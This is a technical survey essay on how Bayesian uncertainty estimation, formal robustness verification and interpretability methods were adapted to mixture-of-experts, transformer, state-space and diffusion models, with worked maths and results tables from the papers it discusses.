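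Their solution was to divide the 32 experts in each MoE layer into two groups of 16, each with its own router. The network makes two copies of the vector for every part of the image and sends one to each group, so it produces two predictions that can differ. Both changes were necessary. Without separate groups, both copies tended to go to the same experts and the predictions barely differed.

The main measure in this work is expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, the gap is 0.15. The calibration error averages these gaps across all confidence levels. An ordinary vision transformer had a calibration error of 0.022 on ImageNet. The MoE version was more accurate but had worse calibration, at 0.033. Splitting the experts reduced this to 0.018 but took about 12% more computation in fine-tuning. Monte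 Carlo dropout with two runs did almost as well on calibration, at 0.019, but made slightly more errors. The split design also worked on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

This October 2021 paper is a better candidate for the first adaptation to MoE than the Bayesian language-model work that began to appear in September 2025. If we count from 2020, when routing to a few experts reached transformers, the lag falls from about five years to between one and two. If we count from Mixtral, it falls from about 20 months to a negative number, because the adapted method existed more than two years before the architecture was widely used. But Allingham and colleagues' models only classified images, so the 2025 date still seems right for MoE language models.

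*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Albus Yizhuo Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, concentrates on the router because tiny changes in the input can easily alter the choice of experts. In the most effective of the thesis's six methods, a small extra network predicts a bell curve around the router's scores for each token. The router draws 35 random sets of scores from this curve and averages the resulting weights before choosing the experts. The curve also includes the correlations between scores, since two experts with similar specialities often suit the same tokens.

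Li tested the methods on Granite, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in elementary science. The best method reduced the calibration error by 94%, from 0.252 to 0.015, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout with 35 runs needs 35 times the computation because it runs the whole network each time. Li repeated only the calculations inside the routers in 10 of the 32 layers, so Monte Carlo dropout added just 2.32% to the computation. The best method added 1.07%.

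Two months later, in November 2025, Dialameh and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the experts themselves. The difficulty is the size of the table of curvatures. In their example, a layer with 11,008 by 4,096 weights, about 45 million in total, would need a table with about 2 quadrillion entries. They treat each expert separately and approximate its table by combining two much smaller ones, so that the main calculation involves tables of only about 100 by 100. Only the tokens that reach an expert count towards its curvature. An expert that the router rarely chooses should therefore end up with wider bell curves, which is appropriate if it has seen little data.

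In March 2026, Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, extended the work on routers to three models. Two of them were also in Dialameh and colleagues' tests: a Qwen model that uses 2.7 billion parameters at a time, and a DeepSeek model with 16 billion in total. The calibration errors on the same set of science questions were:

| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Monte Carlo dropout on the router | 0.252 | 0.037 |
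| Granite | Variational routing | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Qwen | Monte Carlo dropout on the router | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| Qwen | Variational routing | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| Qwen | Laplace over experts | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek | Monte Carlo dropout on the router | 0.168 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek | Variational routing | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek | Laplace over experts | 0.164 | 0.059 |

The starting values differ because the two groups fine-tuned the models separately, so small differences between their results mean little. Variational routing reduced the error by 94% on Granite but by only 68% on DeepSeek. Li and Wicker report less than 1% extra computation in their abstract, but their best-calibrated version adds 1.07% on Granite, the same figure as in the thesis. Dialameh and colleagues report no measured computational overhead in their main results.

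On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek's calibration error was 11.5% with Dialameh and colleagues' method and 10.1% without it, although they write that their method had the best calibration on every benchmark for DeepSeek. Monte Carlo dropout did worse still, at 15.1%. On the other benchmarks, dropout usually helped a little, for example reducing Qwen's error on the science questions from 16.1% to 15.0%. This 2015 method therefore does little when applied to a whole language model, although it works fairly well on a router.

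A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate. A model that got 75% of questions right and reported 75% confidence every time would have zero calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Li therefore also fine-tuned Granite on the elementary science questions and tested whether it became less certain on unfamiliar medical exam questions. The score for this test is the chance that a random medical question gets a higher uncertainty than a random science question, so guessing gives 0.5. When uncertainty was measured by the spread of the model's final output, the score rose from 0.762 with the ordinary router to 0.853 with the best Bayesian one.

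The thesis does not support Li and Wicker's conclusion that the router's internal variance is a better warning sign than the spread of the model's predictions. On the medical questions, the internal variance scored 0.844, while the final output scored 0.853. The internal variance did outperform the spread of the weights that the router gives to experts, which scored 0.692.

The MoE results support Gupta and colleagues' doubts about using only the last layer. When Li changed only the last router, the calibration error was 0.194, compared with 0.015 for the ten layers that had proved most sensitive to noise. When Dialameh and colleagues left out a quarter of the layers at a time, leaving out the first quarter raised Qwen's calibration error from 5.8% to 13.5%, while leaving out the last raised it only to 6.6%. Much of the uncertainty seems to arise before the last layer, which is unfortunate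 because researchers like to work on that layer, since doing so takes little compute and most architectures have a similar one.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these Bayesian methods on a leading MoE language model. The DeepSeek model has 16 billion parameters, about 1.5% of Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion. Li and Wicker report that every openly available model in the top fifty of a popular leaderboard was an MoE when they wrote, but they leave models with more than 70 billion parameters to future work.

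The overhead is small on Granite but may be larger in models with more experts. The best method predicts a variance for each expert and a covariance for each pair of experts, which comes to 820 numbers per token in each layer for Granite's 40 experts and 73,920 for Kimi K2's 384. A simpler version that ignores the correlations avoids this growth, and its calibration error on Granite was only 0.026.

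The tests also used only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Both groups leave longer text to future work. How to get from uncertainty about tokens to uncertainty about a whole answer is therefore still an open problem for Bayesian MoE models. Malinin and Gales tackled this problem for translation in 2020.

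## Verification from ReLU networks to transformers and beyond

The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every number through the network, as in the earlier example with the picture of a 7. It is fast, but it ignores how the numbers depend on each other, so after a few layers the ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Linear relaxation, the method behind the first transformer verifier, keeps some of these dependencies by bounding each number between two linear functions.

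### How linear relaxation works

Suppose a number $x$ inside a network lies between −1 and 3, and the network uses it to compute the lead of "7" over "1" (the difference between their scores) as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x+0.5$. A proof has to show that this lead is always positive. If each term's range is calculated separately, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 3 and $-x$ lies between −3 and 1. The lead then lies between −2.5 and 4.5, which doesn't prove that it is positive. But a lead of −2.5 would require $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to be 0 while $x$ is 3, which is impossible.

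Linear relaxation puts the ReLU between two straight lines. If $x$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

Here that is $0.75x+0.75$. The lower line can be either 0 or $x$, and $x$ leaves the smaller gap here because $u$ is larger than $-l$. Replacing the ReLU with the lower line shows that the lead is at least $x-x+0.5=0.5$. Replacing it with the upper line shows that the lead is at most $1.25-0.25x$, which never exceeds 1.5. The lead therefore stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the proof succeeds.

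A verifier for a whole network starts from the lead and works backwards. The lead is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. The verifier replaces each of these numbers with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative, because it wants the lowest possible lead. This gives a linear function of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step until only the input remains, and has then shown that the lead is at least $w\cdot x+b$ for some weights $w$ and constant $b$. If each pixel can differ from the original picture $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest value of that expression is

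$$w\cdot x_0+b-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If this number is positive, no allowed change can make "1" win. If it is negative, there may be a real counterexample, or the lines may be too far from the curves, and the verifier can't distinguish between these cases.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids the gaps by treating each ReLU as two cases, one in which the output is zero and one in which the input passes through unchanged. It was one of the first verifiers for fully connected networks, in which every number in a layer feeds every number in the next. Its answers are exact, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so probably no exact method is fast on all of them.

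Most later verifiers run faster but fail to prove some properties that hold. AI2 and CROWN both appeared in 2018, and CROWN used the linear bounds described above. CNN-Cert extended this approach to convolutional networks the same year, with few new rules because a convolution is a weighted sum. The first verifiers for convolutional networks came five to six years after AlexNet but only a year or two after Reluplex. For most of the time since AlexNet, there had been no fast verifier to adapt.

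### Why self-attention was harder

The lines described earlier bound a function of one variable, but attention multiplies a query by a key, and both change with the input. The graph of this product is a saddle-shaped surface, so a verifier needs to bound it with planes above and below.

Let $q$ be one number in the query, somewhere between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ the matching number in the key, between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Neither $q-q_L$ nor $k_U-k$ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out $(q-q_L)(k_U-k)\ge 0$ gives one upper plane:

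$$qk\le k_U\,q+q_L\,k-q_L k_U$$

In the same way, $(q_U-q)(k-k_L)\ge 0$ gives another:

$$qk\le k_L\,q+q_U\,k-q_U k_L$$

For $q$ between 1 and 2 and $k$ between −1 and 1, the first plane is $q+k-1$ and the second is $-q+2k+2$.

| $q$ | $k$ | True product | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each plane is exact at one end and too high at the other. Both are too high by 0.5 on average over these ranges of $q$ and $k$, so the ranges alone give no reason to prefer one.

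Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over all positions. A verifier can bound the exponential with two lines and treat the division as multiplication by a reciprocal, which requires more planes. The network then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values, which also vary with the input. One attention layer therefore requires planes for three sets of products (the scores, the softmax and the weighted values), and the gaps from each set loosen the bounds on the next.

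### The first transformer verifier

In February 2020, 32 months after the transformer paper, Shi, Zhang and colleagues combined these steps in what they describe as the first verifier for transformers (*Robustness Verification for Transformers*). They used only the first of the two upper planes, with a matching lower plane.

Shi and colleagues also had to reduce the computation. In a transformer, every position can depend on every other position, so working backwards through attention requires tracking every pair of positions. They instead worked forwards through the attention layers, writing each bound as a function of only the words that were allowed to change, and worked backwards through the other layers. On small test models, this reduced the time from more than 140 seconds to about 25 and left the bounds almost the same.

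The main experiments used transformers with one, two or three layers, trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The verifier let the vector for one word move any distance up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction. Shi and colleagues then looked for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which they could still prove that the answer stayed the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer. The true safe distance can't be larger than that. The averages for ten Yelp reviews were:

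| Layers | Proved with ranges | Proved with linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear relaxation works much better than ranges, but it also gets worse with depth. The proved distance was about half the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer, and 7% of it with three. On a second set of reviews, this share fell more slowly, from 69% to 29%. Letting two words change at once roughly halved the proved distance for the three-layer Yelp model, to 0.035.

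BERT, a leading language model of the time, has 12 layers in its smaller version. Shi and colleagues left such models out because they were "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies". If each extra layer halved the proved distance, the distance for a 12-layer model would be about 0.0001. The researchers also adapted the small models to the verifier by removing a step in which an ordinary transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors by their spread. This made the bounds tighter and had little effect on accuracy.

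### Transformer verification in 2026

Several groups tried to improve on this verifier. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues represented the set of possible vectors differently. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, bounded softmax more tightly, and another 2023 paper replaced softmax with a function that allowed exact proofs, though this took more computation.

In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, presented BuFFeT, which uses both upper planes. The lower of the two planes is always the better bound, but following whichever is lower produces a bent surface, and the number of flat pieces grows exponentially as the bounds pass through more products. BuFFeT avoids this by writing the lower of two planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ as

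$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)$$

Researchers already knew that a line $\alpha x$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, bounds a ReLU from below. Putting this line into the formula gives the plane $(1-\alpha)U_1+\alpha U_2$, which is a valid upper bound for every such $\alpha$. The 2020 verifier's bound is the case $\alpha=0$. The quick version of BuFFeT picks 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule. The slow version adjusts all the $\alpha$ values together, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks, until the lowest possible lead becomes positive.

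Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each on 140 tasks in which one word could change. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. BuFFeT and the 2020 verifier performed about equally well on one-layer models. On six-layer models, BuFFeT's quick version could prove distances up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 verifier could, and its slow version up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the best result was about 2.7 times as large. Typical gains were smaller.

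On one set of six-layer tasks, finding the largest provable distance took 11 seconds with the 2020 verifier, 13 seconds with the quick version of BuFFeT and 16 minutes with the slow version. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with the 2020 verifier, which they call the state of the art, although they also describe Bonaert and colleagues' 2021 method as faster and more precise. So we don't know how much BuFFeT improves on the best earlier verifier.

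The 2020 paper is a first adaptation, but it is hard to call it a working one because it ruled out BERT. BuFFeT has a stronger claim to being a working adaptation, since small classifiers like TinyBERT are in real use and Liu and colleagues can verify them in minutes. But the leading transformers of 2026 are far larger and write text, while all ten of these models choose between two labels. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few or no other words, so a proof about that region may have little bearing on the changes a person could actually make to a sentence. The first adaptation took 32 months, but leading transformers still have no working one after more than nine years.

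### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary network, smaller input changes lead to smaller output changes, so a verifier can usually prove something if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With a router, a tiny input change can make the output jump. Suppose the router keeps two of three experts, the first has a score of 2.0, and the other two are tied at 1.0. An arbitrarily small input change then decides which of the tied experts runs, and that expert gets a weight of 0.27. If one of them outputs 10 and the other −10, switching between them changes the contribution from 2.7 to −2.7. Any valid output bounds at that point must therefore be at least 5.4 apart, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

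*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the input space lies near such ties. The region a verifier checks can easily include a tie, even though inputs exactly on a tie have zero volume. Within a large ball of radius $R$, the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a tie is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon/R$ for two experts and $(\varepsilon/R)^2$ for three. If $\varepsilon/R$ is 0.01, these factors are 0.01 and 0.0001, so most of the difficulty for a verifier should come from single swaps between two experts.

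Tran Huu and colleagues also show that inputs near a tie are easy to detect by comparing the lowest chosen score with the scores of the experts left out. A verifier could use a similar test. If every chosen expert outscores every unchosen expert throughout the region, the router's choice is fixed and the verifier can treat the layer as an ordinary one. Otherwise it has to allow for every expert that could run. It could follow each possibility separately, but if any of three experts could take the last place in each of 24 layers, a single token has $3^{24}$ possible routes, about 280 billion. Merging the possibilities after each layer avoids this but makes the bounds looser.

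The earliest verification work on a model called a mixture of experts is *MoËT* (Vasic and Petrovic, June 2019), which used decision trees as the experts. One version sends each input to a single tree, so a program can turn the whole model into logical rules and check them. This gets around the jumps but does not help when the experts are neural networks.

Other work avoided the jumps by assuming a smooth router. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) derived a limit on how quickly the output of such a model can change, and *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gave a similar one. In the later version, an input change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ moves the score for a class by at most

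$$\sum_i\left(r_i M_i+a_i L_i\right)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of expert $i$, $r_i$ is the fastest rate at which that weight can change, $M_i$ is the expert's highest possible score and $L_i$ is the fastest rate at which that score can change. With two experts for which $r_i=1$, $M_i=1$, $a_i=0.5$ and $L_i=2$, the sum is 4, so an input change of 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.04. But a router that keeps only the top few experts can change a weight instantly. No finite $r_i$ exists for it, and the formula gives no limit.

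In *CertMoE* (October 2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues presented what they call the first certification method for MoE language models that takes routing into account. They tested three models with 14 to 42 billion parameters, far more than any transformer in the BuFFeT tests. In two of these models, changing whole words in the input sent more than half of the tokens to a different set of experts.

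CertMoE relies on randomised smoothing, a statistical method that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input. It first estimates, for each layer, a pool of experts that should contain every expert the router selects if no more than a certain number of words change. Then it restricts the model to those pools and estimates whether the answer would stay the same. The pools have to be fairly large. When Wang and colleagues required the router to keep exactly the same experts, CertMoE certified no inputs on one model, but with pools containing 20% of the experts it certified 64% of them.

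Unlike the proofs of Shi and colleagues, these certificates allow a 10% chance of error, and some constants in the formulas are estimated from samples. Attacks broke between 0% and 17% of CertMoE's certificates, depending on the model and task. On film reviews, attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates from the ordinary smoothing methods, but those methods also certified many more inputs.

Wang and colleagues blame the router for the failures of the ordinary methods. I think the estimated constants are at least as likely a cause.

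Smoothing uses only the model's outputs, and an MoE with fixed weights is still a single function from inputs to outputs, regardless of how its router behaves.

No exact verifier for an MoE language model appears to have been published by December 2026, but a search could easily miss one because verification papers are hard to find by keyword, as Juric and colleagues discovered.

### State-space models

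A state-space model repeatedly updates the same state, so a small error in a bound can grow with the length of the input. In August 2025, Alsmann and Lange proved in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that no program can decide, for every state-space model, whether some input sequence leads the model to a given answer. The question becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length or the numbers have a fixed precision. Real computers use fixed precision, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation, which can be enormous.

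The first certificates came in October 2026. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, carried ranges through a simple classifier with the update $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are the same for every token. If the state is a single number and each input can move by $\delta$, the possible error in the state after $t$ tokens is

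$$r_t=|A|\,r_{t-1}+|B|\,\delta$$

With $A=0.9$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error never exceeds 0.1 for text of any length. With $A=1.1$, it reaches 11.6 after 50 tokens. Thapliyal added a training penalty that keeps $A$ small in this sense, and the share of toxic-comment examples with a certificate rose from 41% to 59%. The guarantee does not extend to Mamba, which computes its update from the current token.

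When the state has several numbers, Thapliyal measures the size of $A$ by adding up the absolute values in each row and taking the largest total. A total below 1 guarantees that the ranges stay bounded, but they can also stay bounded when the total is higher, so 1 is not the exact boundary between models that can and can't be certified, as the paper treats it. If the rows of $A$ are (0.5, 0.9) and (0, 0.5), the largest total is 1.4, yet the error in the second number levels off on its own, and then so does the error in the first. Even when ranges grow without limit, other methods can succeed. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each update rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. The row total is 1.2, yet the true error never exceeds about $4.7\varepsilon$. Ranges describe the possible states as an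 upright rectangle. After each rotation, the verifier has to draw a larger upright rectangle around the tilted one, so after 50 tokens its bound is more than $20{,}000\varepsilon$. Using discs instead of rectangles solves the problem because rotation doesn't change a disc's shape.

Mamba avoids this difficulty because it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor between 0 and 1, so nothing rotates and the repeated updates don't make the ranges any less precise. The ranges still lose a great deal of precision within each step. In the ordinarily trained models of this type that Xie and Alanwar tested, ranges overstated the effect of a tiny input change by a factor of about 500 to 180,000. This factor hardly changed as the added text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

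These were two-layer models that classified film reviews. Xie and Alanwar could not certify any of the ordinarily trained ones against replacing words with synonyms. With special training, a relative of Mamba called minGRU reached 83.7% accuracy, and they could certify its answer for 72.2% of the reviews. This certification covers any number of copies of a passage placed before the review, even if synonyms replace words in both. With the same training, Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. The November 2026 paper is therefore a first adaptation of verification to Mamba-type models, but it is still far from a working method.

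### Diffusion models

It isn't obvious what a verifier should prove about a diffusion model. A classifier should give the same answer when a picture changes slightly, but an image generator is supposed to produce different pictures from different noise. One could fix the noise and prove that a small change to it changes no pixel's value by more than a certain amount. That property is precise, but a model can satisfy it and still produce harmful pictures. It might be more useful to prove that the model never produces a certain kind of picture, but someone would have to define that kind of picture mathematically, probably with a second neural network that can also make mistakes.

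The repeated denoising would also be a problem. If the bounds doubled in width at each of 50 steps, they would end up $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as wide. Some steps may shrink errors instead, so the true growth could be much slower.

No verifier for the output of a trained diffusion model appears to exist yet. The nearest work is *TorchLean* (February 2026), which describes neural networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. It includes the equations for generating a picture and some basic results about the stability of the generation steps. *TorchLean* calls these theorems "deliberately modest", and they do not cover what a trained model will generate.

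### Comparing the lags

The table gives each lag from both starting points:

| Architecture | First verifier | Lag from introduction | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2018 | 29 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Transformer | February 2020 | 32 months | 1 to 2 years |
| MoE language model | October 2026, statistical only | About 6 years from its use in transformers | Almost 3 years |
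| State-space model | October 2026 for a linear one, November 2026 for Mamba | About 5 years from S4, 35 months from Mamba | 2 to 3 years |
| Diffusion model | None found | More than 11 years | More than 4 years |

The lags were similar, at 32 months for transformers, 35 months for Mamba and about 33 months from Mixtral to CertMoE, but this is probably a coincidence. The third lag is measured from a popular model instead of the first paper on an architecture, and CertMoE provides statistical estimates, while the other two methods provide proofs. The models also differ in size by a factor of thousands.

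## Interpretability from image filters to experts and diffusion text models

Interpretability tools have usually reached new architectures sooner than verifiers, because a roughly right explanation can still be useful, while a proof with one false step is invalid. But bad explanations can remain accepted for years because nobody has the right answer to compare them with, as happened with several of the tools that arrived first.

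### From filters to features

In November 2013, 11 months after the AlexNet paper, Zeiler and Fergus published pictures of the patterns that AlexNet's filters respond to. Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field that the early layers detected edges and the deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers soon produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map hardly changed, so those kinds can't be explaining what the network has learned.

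Neither tool showed how a network gets from edges to objects. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues addressed this by studying circuits, which are groups of units whose connecting weights a person can read as a small algorithm. In InceptionV1, a CNN from 2014, they found a unit that detects cars from windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. This was more than seven years after AlexNet, and transformers already dominated language processing.

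The quick tool for transformers was the attention map, which draws the model's attention weights as lines between words. Making one takes almost no work because the model already computes the weights, and several groups did so in 2019. Critics objected the same year that the weights don't reliably show which words determined the answer. For example, if two words have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 don't mean the first word mattered more, because swapping the weights wouldn't change the output.

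Elhage and colleagues extended circuit analysis to transformers in December 2021. They needed new mathematics because any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, and attention moves information between positions. They studied models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and found a mechanism for continuing repeated text. After reading "Mrs Dalloway", for example, a model can predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

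Feed-forward layers were harder to explain because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A network can store more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction instead of a number of its own. For example, two numbers have room for three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

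$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D f+b_D$$

In a common version, training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$, where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. SAEs for small language models appeared in September 2023, and SAEs for models with billions of parameters followed by mid-2024.

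| Tool | First public version | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Filter pictures for CNNs | November 2013 | 11 months after AlexNet |
| Circuits in CNNs | March 2020 | 7 years after AlexNet |
| Attention maps for transformers | 2019 | About 2 years after the transformer |
| Circuits in transformers | December 2021 | 4½ years after the transformer |
| SAEs for transformers | September 2023 | 6 years after the transformer |

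The longer lags are partly due to the time it took to invent the tools. Circuit analysis reached transformers only 21 months after it first appeared for CNNs. Barez and colleagues criticize SAEs, pointing out that an SAE can copy a vector accurately without following the network's own computation, and that a feature with a sensible name may not affect what the network does next.

### State-space models

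When Mamba appeared in December 2023, researchers already had interpretability tools built for transformers. Four months later, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent design, and nearly everything worked without changes.

The first tool was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For each behaviour, they averaged the internal vectors for the answers that show it and subtracted the average for the answers that don't:

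$$v=\mathrm{mean}(h\mid\text{behaviour})-\mathrm{mean}(h\mid\text{opposite})$$

They then added a multiple of $v$, usually between −3 and 3 times, while the model answered new questions.

Steering a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters changed the probability of an answer by at most 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Both models responded modestly even at their best layers, but the figures don't allow a precise comparison because they are for different behaviours. Steering had almost no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. An RWKV model with 7 billion parameters also responded less than a Llama 2 transformer of that size, though more consistently.

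Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information from earlier text has to pass through the state. Adding a vector to the state did steer them. In one demonstration, a single addition just before the reply made RWKV write a story in French about dogs. But steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the stream also changes the state.

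The second tool was the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The final prediction depends on the stream after layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add:

$$\mathrm{output}=\mathrm{Norm}\left[h_\ell+\sum_{k\ge\ell}F_k(h_k)\right]W_U$$

Here $F_k$ is what a later layer adds, Norm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ turns it into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out the sum. This often works badly in early layers, because they represent information differently from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$. A short training run fits $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

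The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. The only oddity was that in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens tended to return the current input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and decode output tokens, so a vector that has hardly changed decodes to the original token.

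The third test measured whether the right answer can be recovered from a model's internals when its output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes, a kind of simple classifier, on the residual stream for easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

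| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mamba, the best of these probes scored 0.98 on text sentiment but hardly better than chance on modular arithmetic. Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular arithmetic when it was supposed to answer correctly, so there may have been little knowledge for the probes to find.

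All three tools transferred quickly because they use only the residual stream. The tuned lens requires each block to read the stream and add its result, whether the block contains attention or a recurrent update. The idea came partly from a 2016 study that read early predictions out of image CNNs built the same way. The lens may suit Mamba better than it suits the original 2017 transformer, which rescaled the whole stream after every addition. Paulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether the lens's assumptions hold for that design. Almost all recent transformers rescale only the copy that each block reads.

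Methods that depend on the blocks' internal workings needed more work. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a model to divide its output score among its inputs, and the shares should add up to the same total at every layer. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, June 2024) showed that this total changes at three places in Mamba: the activation function, the recurrent update, and a gate that multiplies two signals.

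Suppose the gate multiplies two signals, $2x$ and $x$, so its output is $2x^2$. At $x=3$ the output is 18. The basic method multiplies the input by the slope of the output, which gives $3\times 12=36$, twice the correct total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fix this by treating half of the output as a constant, which halves the slope. For the recurrent update, they hold constant the matrices that Mamba computes from the current token ($A_t$, $B_t$ and a third that reads out the state).

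This repair came six months after Mamba, while the first verifier for Mamba came after 35 months. Both groups had to write new rules for components that transformers lack, but an attribution method, unlike a verifier, may treat a changing number as a constant if the resulting explanations hold up in tests.

### Why editing one expert layer affects others

A mixture-of-experts model still has a residual stream, so researchers can steer and probe it as before. But each router also takes the stream as input, and a tiny change to the stream can make it select a different expert. A change at one layer can therefore change which experts run in the next, and their output may change the selection in the layer after that.

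Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact, shows how far this can spread. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model that runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token in each layer. They edited layer 7 with methods designed for ordinary transformers, and then looked at which experts ran in later layers for 1,000 facts that they had not edited. Their measure is the number of experts chosen both before and after, divided by the number chosen at either time. If seven of the eight stay the same, the overlap is 7/9, or 78%. The table gives the overlap in layers 11 to 20, and the last column converts it into an approximate number of experts:

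| Editing method | Overlap | Experts unchanged, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA (small set of added weights) | 16% | 2.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 49% | 5.2 |
| UnKE (an editor for ordinary transformers) | 50% | 5.3 |
| MoEEdit without its projection step | 74% | 6.8 |
| MoEEdit | 87% | 7.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer therefore caused later layers to send unrelated facts to mostly different experts. Gu and colleagues limit this with a projection that allows an expert's weights to change only in directions unused by the inputs from a set of protected facts. If those inputs always have the form $(a,0)$, for example, the edit may change only the weights that multiply the second number. The expert's output for the protected facts then stays the same, and so does the input to the next router.

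The projection explains only part of MoEEdit's lead. When Gu and colleagues removed it, the lead over UnKE fell from 37 points to 24. MoEEdit also spread its changes over layers 3 to 7, while the other methods had to fit theirs into layer 7, which may account for some of the difference. A later editor, from *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026), had an overlap of 66% to 70% on unedited facts in the same model, lower than MoEEdit's but higher than that of the older methods.

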